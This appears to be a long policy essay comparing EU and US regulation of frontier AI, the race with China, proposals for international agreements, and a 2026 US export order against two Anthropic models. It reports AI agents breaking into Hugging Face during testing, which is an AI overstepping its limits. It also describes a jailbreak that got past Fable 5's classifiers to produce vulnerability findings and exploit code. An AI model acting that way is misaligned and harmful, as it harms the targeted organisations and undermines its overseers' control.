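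Europe risks less at home than the United States does from strict rules on American developers. But when European governments had companies of their own to protect, they behaved much as Washington does, which weakens the claim about lobbying. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace binding rules on the models behind general-purpose AI with codes of conduct. At the time, France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young developers that hoped to compete.

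Foreign companies can lobby in Brussels too. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act. Vranken is partisan, but the incentive he describes is plausible, and it grows with the size of the market, because companies that would lose too much by leaving Europe have good reason to spend money on shaping its rules.

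### A text to copy, and the cost of waiting

Other governments want rules of this kind. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. The Straits Times' *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* reported that Russell had said in February that "middle powers" outside the United States and China were open to stricter regulation, and had cited the EU's rules.

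The Commission has yet to decide a case against a frontier developer, so nobody knows how the European law's duties would hold up if a company challenged them in court. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was still working on a blueprint for testing models before release. The Trump administration already has a voluntary framework for such reviews, but other governments can't copy it because the White House does not plan to publish it.

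Governments will also copy untested rules, as American states did with the computing threshold in Biden's short-lived executive order. A working European law would probably be a better model than that order, but it may not determine whether others legislate.

Virkkunen's remarks suggest that Europe would lose less by waiting for Washington than supporters of acting first assume, if courts and states produce similar safeguards anyway. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and state laws require less of developers than the AI Act does. According to Uuk, von der Leyen said after the midterm elections that working with Congress on global rules would take time.

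A delay matters more when the important period is shorter. In the invented example used earlier, a European law scored 0.30 (a reach of 0.5 and a 0.6 chance of enforcement) and an American law had a reach of 0.9. Treat these as scores per year, and suppose that the American law is certain to pass but arrives late. If only the next four years matter, the European law scores 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, and the American law does better if it arrives within about two years and eight months. If only the next two years matter, it has to arrive within sixteen months.

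Those calculations use assumptions that favor the American law. With the earlier 0.25 chance of passing, it would score lower than the European law even if it took effect tomorrow. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon therefore have the strongest reason to prefer the European law, which already exists. Europe also loses nothing by enforcing its law while Congress deliberates, unless enforcement makes an American law less likely.

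### Whether the law is already out of date

In the Center for European Policy Analysis's *How — and who — should govern AI?*, Alina Polyakova, who heads the Washington think tank, makes the best-known version of the objection that laws cannot keep pace with AI. She argues that legislators are not technologists and cannot foresee what AI will do, so regulations are "out of date almost upon arrival". In her view, AI capabilities outgrew the AI Act within two years. She expects better results from safeguards that companies build into their models.

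Defenders can reply that the Act's wording has aged fairly well because it is general. According to 24 Chasa, it obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include losing control of a model. The legislators of 2024 had not seen an AI agent break into a company, but their law has a category for it. The Act's timing has aged worse, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing and the Act reaches foreign developers mainly through what they sell.

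The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice, which officials and outside experts can revise without a vote in the European Parliament. The Act itself took just over three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to enactment. The first Code took about ten months, from the autumn of 2024 to July 2025, and was more than two months late. A revision might go faster because the drafters would not start from nothing. Even ten months is slow for a field in which AI agents were breaking into real organisations a year after the Code appeared.

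The Code is the easiest part of the European system to update, but it is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a revision can decline to sign it and try to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

Polyakova's alternative of leaving safeguards to developers has the opposite problem. Companies can change their safeguards overnight, but nobody can make them do it. She was writing when President Trump signed his mostly voluntary order in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Act did not prevent the break-in either, so the incident doesn't strengthen the case for the Act, but it does weaken the case for relying on developers.

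### Regulating what Europe does not build

Other critics doubt that officials can supervise a technology that hardly anyone in their jurisdiction makes. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the European think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise compounds across capabilities, talent and the ability to evaluate systems. She said Europe needs enough technical depth, though it does not need to win the race to build larger models. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues that technical credibility requires real research capability.

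Von der Leyen responds that Europe can draw the greatest value from AI without developing the frontier models. That may be right about using AI in factories and hospitals, but it has little bearing on inspecting a model. She conceded in the same speech that Europe needs capabilities of its own, particularly for national security. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said in December that Europe has to catch up with the leaders in advanced AI, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

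Some of the people best able to examine frontier models work outside the companies that build them, and a regulator can hire them wherever it is based. According to 24 Chasa, the AI Office has engaged independent researchers to help with supervision, including specialists from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI.

Expertise is not enough if the Commission cannot check a company's test results, and it would have this problem even if the company were in Paris. The open letter's point about self-declarations therefore matters more than the developers' nationality. Inspection may also be getting harder. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically more difficult to monitor. With a unit of 36 people, the AI Office probably has the expertise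 to ask good questions but not to check every answer.

### Whether strict rules keep European companies small

Polyakova raises the economic objection, also published by CEPA, that Europe's focus on risk limited its companies' ability to develop frontier models, slowed AI adoption and discouraged American firms from offering their products to Europeans.

The AI Act cannot be the main cause of Europe's lag in frontier models, because its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, when American companies were already far ahead. Investors may have anticipated the law, and older European rules may have done some damage. The Act's heaviest duties also start at 10^25 training operations, a scale that few European companies have come near. That threshold might discourage a company that was about to reach it, but it does not explain why a company never had the money to train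 such a large model.

European founders mostly attribute Europe's lag in AI to causes other than AI safety rules. In November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and DeepL, wrote to EU leaders that Europe was competing with a fraction of the capital, computing power and scale of the United States and China, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They had a reason to stress budgets because they were asking for public money. But their list of demands begins with binding cuts to red tape and a single set of company rules across the EU. Those demands seem to be more about dealing with 27 legal systems than about safety duties on large models.

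The other explanations are easy to document:

- **Capital.** The EU's programme for seven large AI computing centres is worth €30 billion, a small fraction of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that the programme's managers extended the deadline for bids because national governments needed more time.
- **Energy.** Von der Leyen said that Europe cannot remain an industrial powerhouse if its energy prices are structurally too high. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity.
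- **Scale.** She also said that Europe still fragments its capital, its networks and its purchasing power, which makes it harder for a start-up to grow across borders.

Von der Leyen contradicts Polyakova on AI adoption. The National (2026) reports that she told French employers in August that European businesses were taking up AI at a similar pace to their American competitors. Neither gave figures when making these claims, and both have a position to defend, so the question remains open.

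There is little evidence that the frontier AI rules held back a European rival to OpenAI. European regulation as a whole may well be one reason European technology companies stay small, but the frontier rules are a minor part of it.

The signatories of the open letter go further and claim that full enforcement would benefit European companies. It might, since the heaviest duties fall mostly on American developers. But the argument is awkward to make in public because it supports the suspicion in Washington that the law is protectionist.

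### Whether European rules should spread

Even if European rules do spread, that may not be desirable. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who studied the Brussels Effect on AI in 2022, were perhaps 75% confident that a stronger effect was desirable. They were more confident that improving the quality of EU rules was worthwhile, and expected that work to do more good than trying to make the rules spread further. The AI Act was still a draft then, and legislators had not settled whether it would cover general-purpose systems.

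The spread of EU rules to other countries works against a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract companies. But any mistakes in the rules spread too. A government that copied the AI Act's computing threshold without the Commission's power to add smaller models could miss some dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act runs this risk because it would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

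Mistakes in European rules are also easier to correct when companies choose to apply those rules worldwide than when other countries copy them into law. A correction in Brussels reaches all the companies at once, but if twenty parliaments have copied the text, each has to amend its own law, and some won't. Governments may also avoid rules that conflict with Europe's, to spare their companies the cost of complying with both. That leaves fewer approaches to compare and fewer chances to notice that the European one is wrong.

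## The argument that neither should act alone

The arguments for American and for European leadership both assume that one government should go first. People reject that assumption for different and partly conflicting reasons. Some believe that regulation in the United States or Europe would give China the lead in AI, so no Western government should regulate until China does. Others want the United States and the EU to divide the work. Still others think that only an international agreement can control a technology that crosses borders so easily.

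### The race with China

Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, made the race argument at a conference in Brussels. "We're in an AI war with China," he said, according to TAG24's *EU should side with Washington in "AI war" with China*, and he warned that if China won, it might use its technological edge to coerce Europe economically. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has used the argument against European law, calling regulations such as the AI Act "innovation killers" in March 2026, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026).

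A rule slows the companies it binds but not their Chinese competitors. If the American lead is short, even a modest delay could erase it. The argument therefore depends on how long the lead is and how much delay a rule would cause.

Current estimates put the lead at several months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

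Both figures are imperfect measures of China's distance from the United States. Epoch AI's compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, regardless of country. It is a usable stand-in because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it would miss a strong closed Chinese model. The British figure compares the countries more directly, but only for two models in one field. Both figures also leave out unreleased models, so if American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, the real American lead is larger.

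It is also unclear how much a four-month lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, and why people who worry about the race give so little attention to manufacturing, energy, alliances and the deployment of AI.

### What a delay would cost

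Suppose that American developers are 120 days ahead of Chinese developers, who progress at a steady pace whatever the Americans do. If Congress requires 30 days of independent testing before any release, customers get each American model 30 days later, and the lead they see falls from 120 days to 90. As long as developers keep working on the next model during testing, that lead stays at 90 days however many models are tested, and the lead inside the laboratories stays at 120.

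A one-year halt to training is very different. If a year without training is a year without progress, American developers would go from four months ahead to eight months behind, or from seven months ahead to five months behind. This overstates the loss somewhat, because researchers could still improve their methods during the halt. Chinese progress might also slow, since some of it may come from learning from American models. But to preserve any of a four-month lead, Chinese developers would have to slow to less than a third of their normal pace.

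The race argument is a strong objection to a long halt but a weak one to a short test. Defenders of testing can say that the race is about development, and that testing delays only release.

The rejoinder is that delaying a model's release is hard to separate from delaying development. Developers use their newest models to write code and help with research, so a rule that also restricted internal deployment would slow work on the next model. Answering testers' questions also takes engineers' time away from training. Suppose a developer with a 120-day lead finishes a new model every 120 days, and each test delays the next model by 30 days. The lead would disappear after four models, which would take 600 days, or about twenty months. If each test delayed the next model by only ten days, the lead would last for twelve models, or a little over four years. A late release also costs the developer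 a month of sales, which help to pay for later training.

Supporters of American action want rules that apply inside the laboratory, but those rules are the most likely to slow development. Reporting incidents takes a company almost no time, but having to test a model before its own staff can use it could delay its work considerably.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is at least three times as long as a four-month lead, so he combines slower development with restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express objects that he wants the United States to both slow down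 and widen its lead. These aims are compatible only if the restrictions slow China by more than the pacing slows American companies, and nobody can be confident of that.

The race argument is also a much stronger reason to oppose strict American rules on training than to oppose European rules on release. An American rule on training would slow only the American side. Europe has little lead to lose, and the AI Act covers Chinese as well as American developers that make models available there, so a European test before release would delay both in the European market.

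### Whether China would race anyway

The race argument assumes that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute that models this choice as a game between two players. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much each player would lose if AI escaped control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both players can pause, both can race, or the leader can pause while the laggard races to catch up. In a fourth case, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

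If both sides want to pause but don't trust each other, a promise that each can check may be enough. But if the laggard would sprint, the leader should not pause alone. According to the newspaper's account, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. If so, telling Beijing in detail about incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could do more to end the sprint than another round of export controls.

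A model like this shows what follows from its assumptions, but not which case the United States and China are in. Statements like Trump's still matter, because a government that believes the winner takes everything has very little reason to accept any agreement.

### Governments and companies playing the rules

Governments writing AI rules have competitors other than China in mind. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a contest in which governments use AI regulation, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote their national interests, while companies try to steer the contest or capture the rules. Each government then faces a trade-off. A government that is stricter than its neighbours risks regulatory arbitrage, in which companies shift their activity to wherever the rules are loosest. If every government goes its own way, the rules fragment and companies have to comply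 with all of them.

European examples include the 2023 push to soften the AI Act and the EU's newer "tech sovereignty" package, which would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to TAG24. In the United States, the government complains that European digital laws unfairly target American companies, while it promotes those companies abroad. In June 2026 it offered the EU an AI partnership built around pro-innovation regulation, joint research and exports of AI packages to partner countries. Some European governments feared that the offer was a way to promote America's own AI industry, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Investor.bg's *САЩ предлагат на ЕС АІ партньорство* (2026).

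Companies do the same, as when OpenAI used national standards to argue against separate state rules. Amodei wants the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that companies can coordinate on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called that request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Gomez also has an interest, because he competes with those companies.

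Companies can threaten to leave a jurisdiction over its regulations. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. If a company moved its laboratory but kept selling in Europe, the AI Act would still apply to it, but it might escape a rule on training in the place it left.

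California's SB 53 is the closest test of whether frontier developers relocate to avoid regulation. Almost a year after it took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence that regulation does not drive developers away, because the law requires little that these companies were not already doing. They might respond differently to a stricter law.

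Data centres are harder to move than headquarters. Bertoldi and Buti (2026), in *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble*, expect the newly elected Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Georgia to tighten regulation of data centres or even impose moratoriums. They doubt that companies could shift construction on a large scale to states that remain Republican, because data centres cannot be built in remote areas and Republican governors who let in too many would risk losing re-election. The forecast concerns local opposition to buildings and is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to safety rules. But it suggests that developers could not quickly move training capacity to wherever the law is loosest, even within one country.

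Arbitrage is therefore a better argument against rules tied to a place than against rules tied to a company or a market.

### Dividing the work

If the United States and the European Union are good at different things, they could split the job. The United States would cover training, security and internal use, which it can reach most directly. The EU would cover release, transparency and user protection, where the AI Act already applies. Each would accept the other's findings, so a developer would go through one set of security tests and prepare one set of release documents.

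This is attractive because it would combine American reach with European strictness. It would also spare the AI Office's small unit from trying to check things inside companies that it may not be able to see.

But this division of work would succeed only if both governments did their share. In the invented example above, leaving the regulation of training to Washington would cut the expected influence over it from 0.30, the European law's score, to 0.225, the American law's. The division would help only if the chance of an American law rose above one third. Until then, the overlap between the two systems is a kind of insurance, and it probably costs companies less than they claim, since much of the safety testing they do for one regulator will also serve another.

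The two halves are also hard to separate, because an official deciding whether a model is safe to sell will want to know how it behaved in the laboratory. EU regulators would have to rely on Washington for details of testing incidents that they now request directly from companies.

Acting together would take a good deal of trust. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* lists three barriers to closer cooperation: American policy is unpredictable, Europeans have no common position on China, and Washington gives too little weight to its allies' interests. The think tank sees more room for cooperation on older kinds of chips, where American and European interests are closer. The American decision in June to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models must have strengthened European doubts.

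In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. But Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that Europe's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". A formal division of labour would require negotiating that legislation, because Brussels would have to stop enforcing some of it.

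A looser arrangement looks more realistic. Each government would keep all its powers but share incident reports and test results with the other. Companies would lose most of the savings from a closer arrangement, but neither government would have to depend on the other's politics.

### An international agreement

The race argument is also the best argument for an international agreement. In the example above, a one-year halt turns a four-month lead into an eight-month deficit only because China keeps training. If both countries stopped for the same year, the lead would still be four months. Incidents also cross borders, as the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal showed.

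The proposals under discussion don't claim that national rules are not worth much until there is a global one, though some people draw that conclusion. Governments have so far agreed to much less than the word "agreement" suggests.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which don't have to happen in order. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to their work, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express, he envisages four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

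Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Trump refused to slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance. That reaction is unsurprising, since the plan combines talks with Beijing and tighter restrictions on China.

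Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. That conflict of interest is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but a weaker reason for having none.

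By November, Amodei (2026) was asking legislators for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors without people) and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He does not make these laws conditional on a deal with China.

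After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but the announcement placed no limit on what either may train. Three days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so he seems more open to a bargain with Beijing than to a body with many members.

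*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that 20 countries issued a joint statement on frontier AI on the day of Trump's speech. The signatories, which include Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey but not the United States, said that UN members should "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

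In September, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a Technology Stability Board modeled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the new board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That is a rather different job from monitoring and making recommendations. A body that only makes recommendations can publish a bad test result, but it can't stop a company from releasing the model.

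Solomon raised the idea with other G7 ministers, and November's open letter to the European Council called on the EU to back it. On 3 December he said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly", but he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US midterms, according to the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026). It had not persuaded Trump before the elections. According to Uuk's summary of the report, the EU hopes that a weaker president and a public backlash against technology companies will make a deal more likely, and it is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

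The midterms may help less than Brussels hopes. The president negotiates treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes, and Democrats will have 56. In *Friendlier Congress, restless president*, ECFR expects the new Congress to be friendlier to Europeans but to have little interest in constraining the administration on foreign policy. It also expects Trump to look abroad for successes to build his legacy. An AI agreement could be one, and Altman has told him that it might win him the Nobel Peace Prize.

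The European Commission is calling for a global pact on AI, but the EU's heads of government have not yet agreed on what it should contain. They held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November and agreed to return to it in February 2027, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026).

The US leads Pax Silica, an international alliance it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. EU governments at first refused to let the Commission open talks on joining. The EU joined on 25 June 2026 by signing a non-binding declaration, which infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* described as a form of vassalage.

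On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a broader text, the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The ten countries agreed to protect sensitive technologies together and to set up working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on the security of "super intelligence". The declaration is not binding, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"*.

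The EU did not sign. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that its members had objected to vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to the risk to their freedom to regulate. The worry about regulation seems reasonable, since a working group on pro-innovation policy would be a natural place for American officials to argue against the AI Act. Key4biz, citing La Repubblica, expected the EU to sign within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

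The alliance also complicates any agreement Europe might build without Washington. CERRE advises the EU to form a "countermodel" with middle powers such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Three of those four have signed the San Francisco Declaration. It does not bar them from joining a European scheme as well, but they may hesitate to join one that Washington sees as a rival.

### Checking that everyone complies

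If the United States and China agreed to limits, each would need to know that the other was keeping them. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions.

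Governments could instead limit inputs that are easier to see, such as chips or electricity, although Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around such limits. Or they could put inspectors inside the laboratories. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which suggests that a company can operate with such access, but Anthropic invited them. China and the United States would each have to admit inspectors whom the other trusted.

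The case for waiting is weakest on verification, because a treaty would need people who know how to inspect a frontier laboratory, and nobody has much practice at it. A national law that required inspections would train them and show which checks work. It would reduce the American lead only slightly if the inspections did not delay training. The United States could then offer China a tested method of verification, which it cannot do today.

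## What the US government can already do to an AI company

The US government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter based on an existing export statute, and the company switched off its two strongest models for customers worldwide in under five hours. The government's other powers are slower or weaker, and Congress wrote none of the laws behind them for frontier AI.

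| Power | Legal basis | What sets it off | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Officials see a risk that foreign military or intelligence users will get the technology | Using a model online may not count as an export |
| Export controls on chips | The same act | The same kind of risk | Buyers can rent chips abroad, and officials can approve sales |
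| Testing agreements | An executive order and the developer's consent | A developer volunteers a model | The developer can refuse |
| Procurement | Defence purchasing rules | The Pentagon judges a supplier to be a risk | It affects government business, and courts can overturn it |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | It concerns customers more than training |
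| Congressional investigation | Congress's power to inquire | A committee decides to act | It can compel evidence but cannot order a change |

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A technique for getting round such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

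On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but Anthropic kept them running. The source said the government cited a national security threat but did not describe it.

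The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic would need a licence from the Commerce Department to give any of them access. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m., but the company's other models kept working.

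The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned that the restriction could also apply to customers' own products. If a company's sales software sent requests to Fable 5, for example, any foreign employee who used the software might be accessing the model indirectly.

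*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given an older version, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, and that some of them still had it a week after the order. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they still had it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

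### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

The government and Anthropic disagree about what Amazon found. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave users of Fable 5, the public model, the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the restricted one.

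Anthropic responded on the day of the order that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, concedes that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

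If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners protects very little. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it tested only what Amazon's report contained. An official could reasonably worry that a bypass that worked for a mild request would also work for a more harmful one.

The outside experts who spoke up mostly sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report because Anthropic showed it to her, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. It is unclear how many of them had seen the report.

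Officials also complained about how Anthropic behaved. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also said that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware. A source close to the company denied this to Fox Business and said that the first call included only a demand to take the model down, with no details. Another person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

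Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless CAISI reached its view after the order was issued. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve the discrepancy.

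### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Officials send such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

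Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the letter's legal basis was shaky. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to people from every country. It warned of an unacceptable risk that such users would obtain the models but didn't explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

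The government would have a harder time showing that someone who asks Fable 5 a question has received an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". But a user receives only the model's answer, not its weights or code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

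The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a controlled release.

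On this reading, the order had its strongest legal basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights, and its weakest for customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected. Commerce might have had a better case if it had put model weights on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have done so, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 because it "stifled American innovation". Sanctions law offers no easy substitute. The president's emergency powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but Congress barred their use against "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

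A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the judge may have nothing left to decide. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated. A developer that is quickly losing customers has good reason to settle long before a court rules, so an order can be almost as effective even if its legality is doubtful.

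The order also needed few people's agreement. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. No court or independent panel examined the evidence first. The closest thing to a standard is an administration official's statement to Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Nobody has published a way to measure that level.

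The order also did not create a duty to make models safe. Anthropic could have obeyed it by selling Fable 5 only to verified Americans, even if it never fixed the bypass. An export rule applies only when there is a foreign recipient. It can disrupt a laboratory's internal work by locking out foreign staff, but it cannot govern how the remaining staff train or test a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, a licence requirement for foreign customers would not have stopped them.

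Of the four factors that determine a government's influence, the order scored very high on reach because it affected customers on every continent. It scored low on strictness because it required no general precautions, and low on durability because it lasted 18 days.

### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained off limits until 30 June, when Lutnick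 withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

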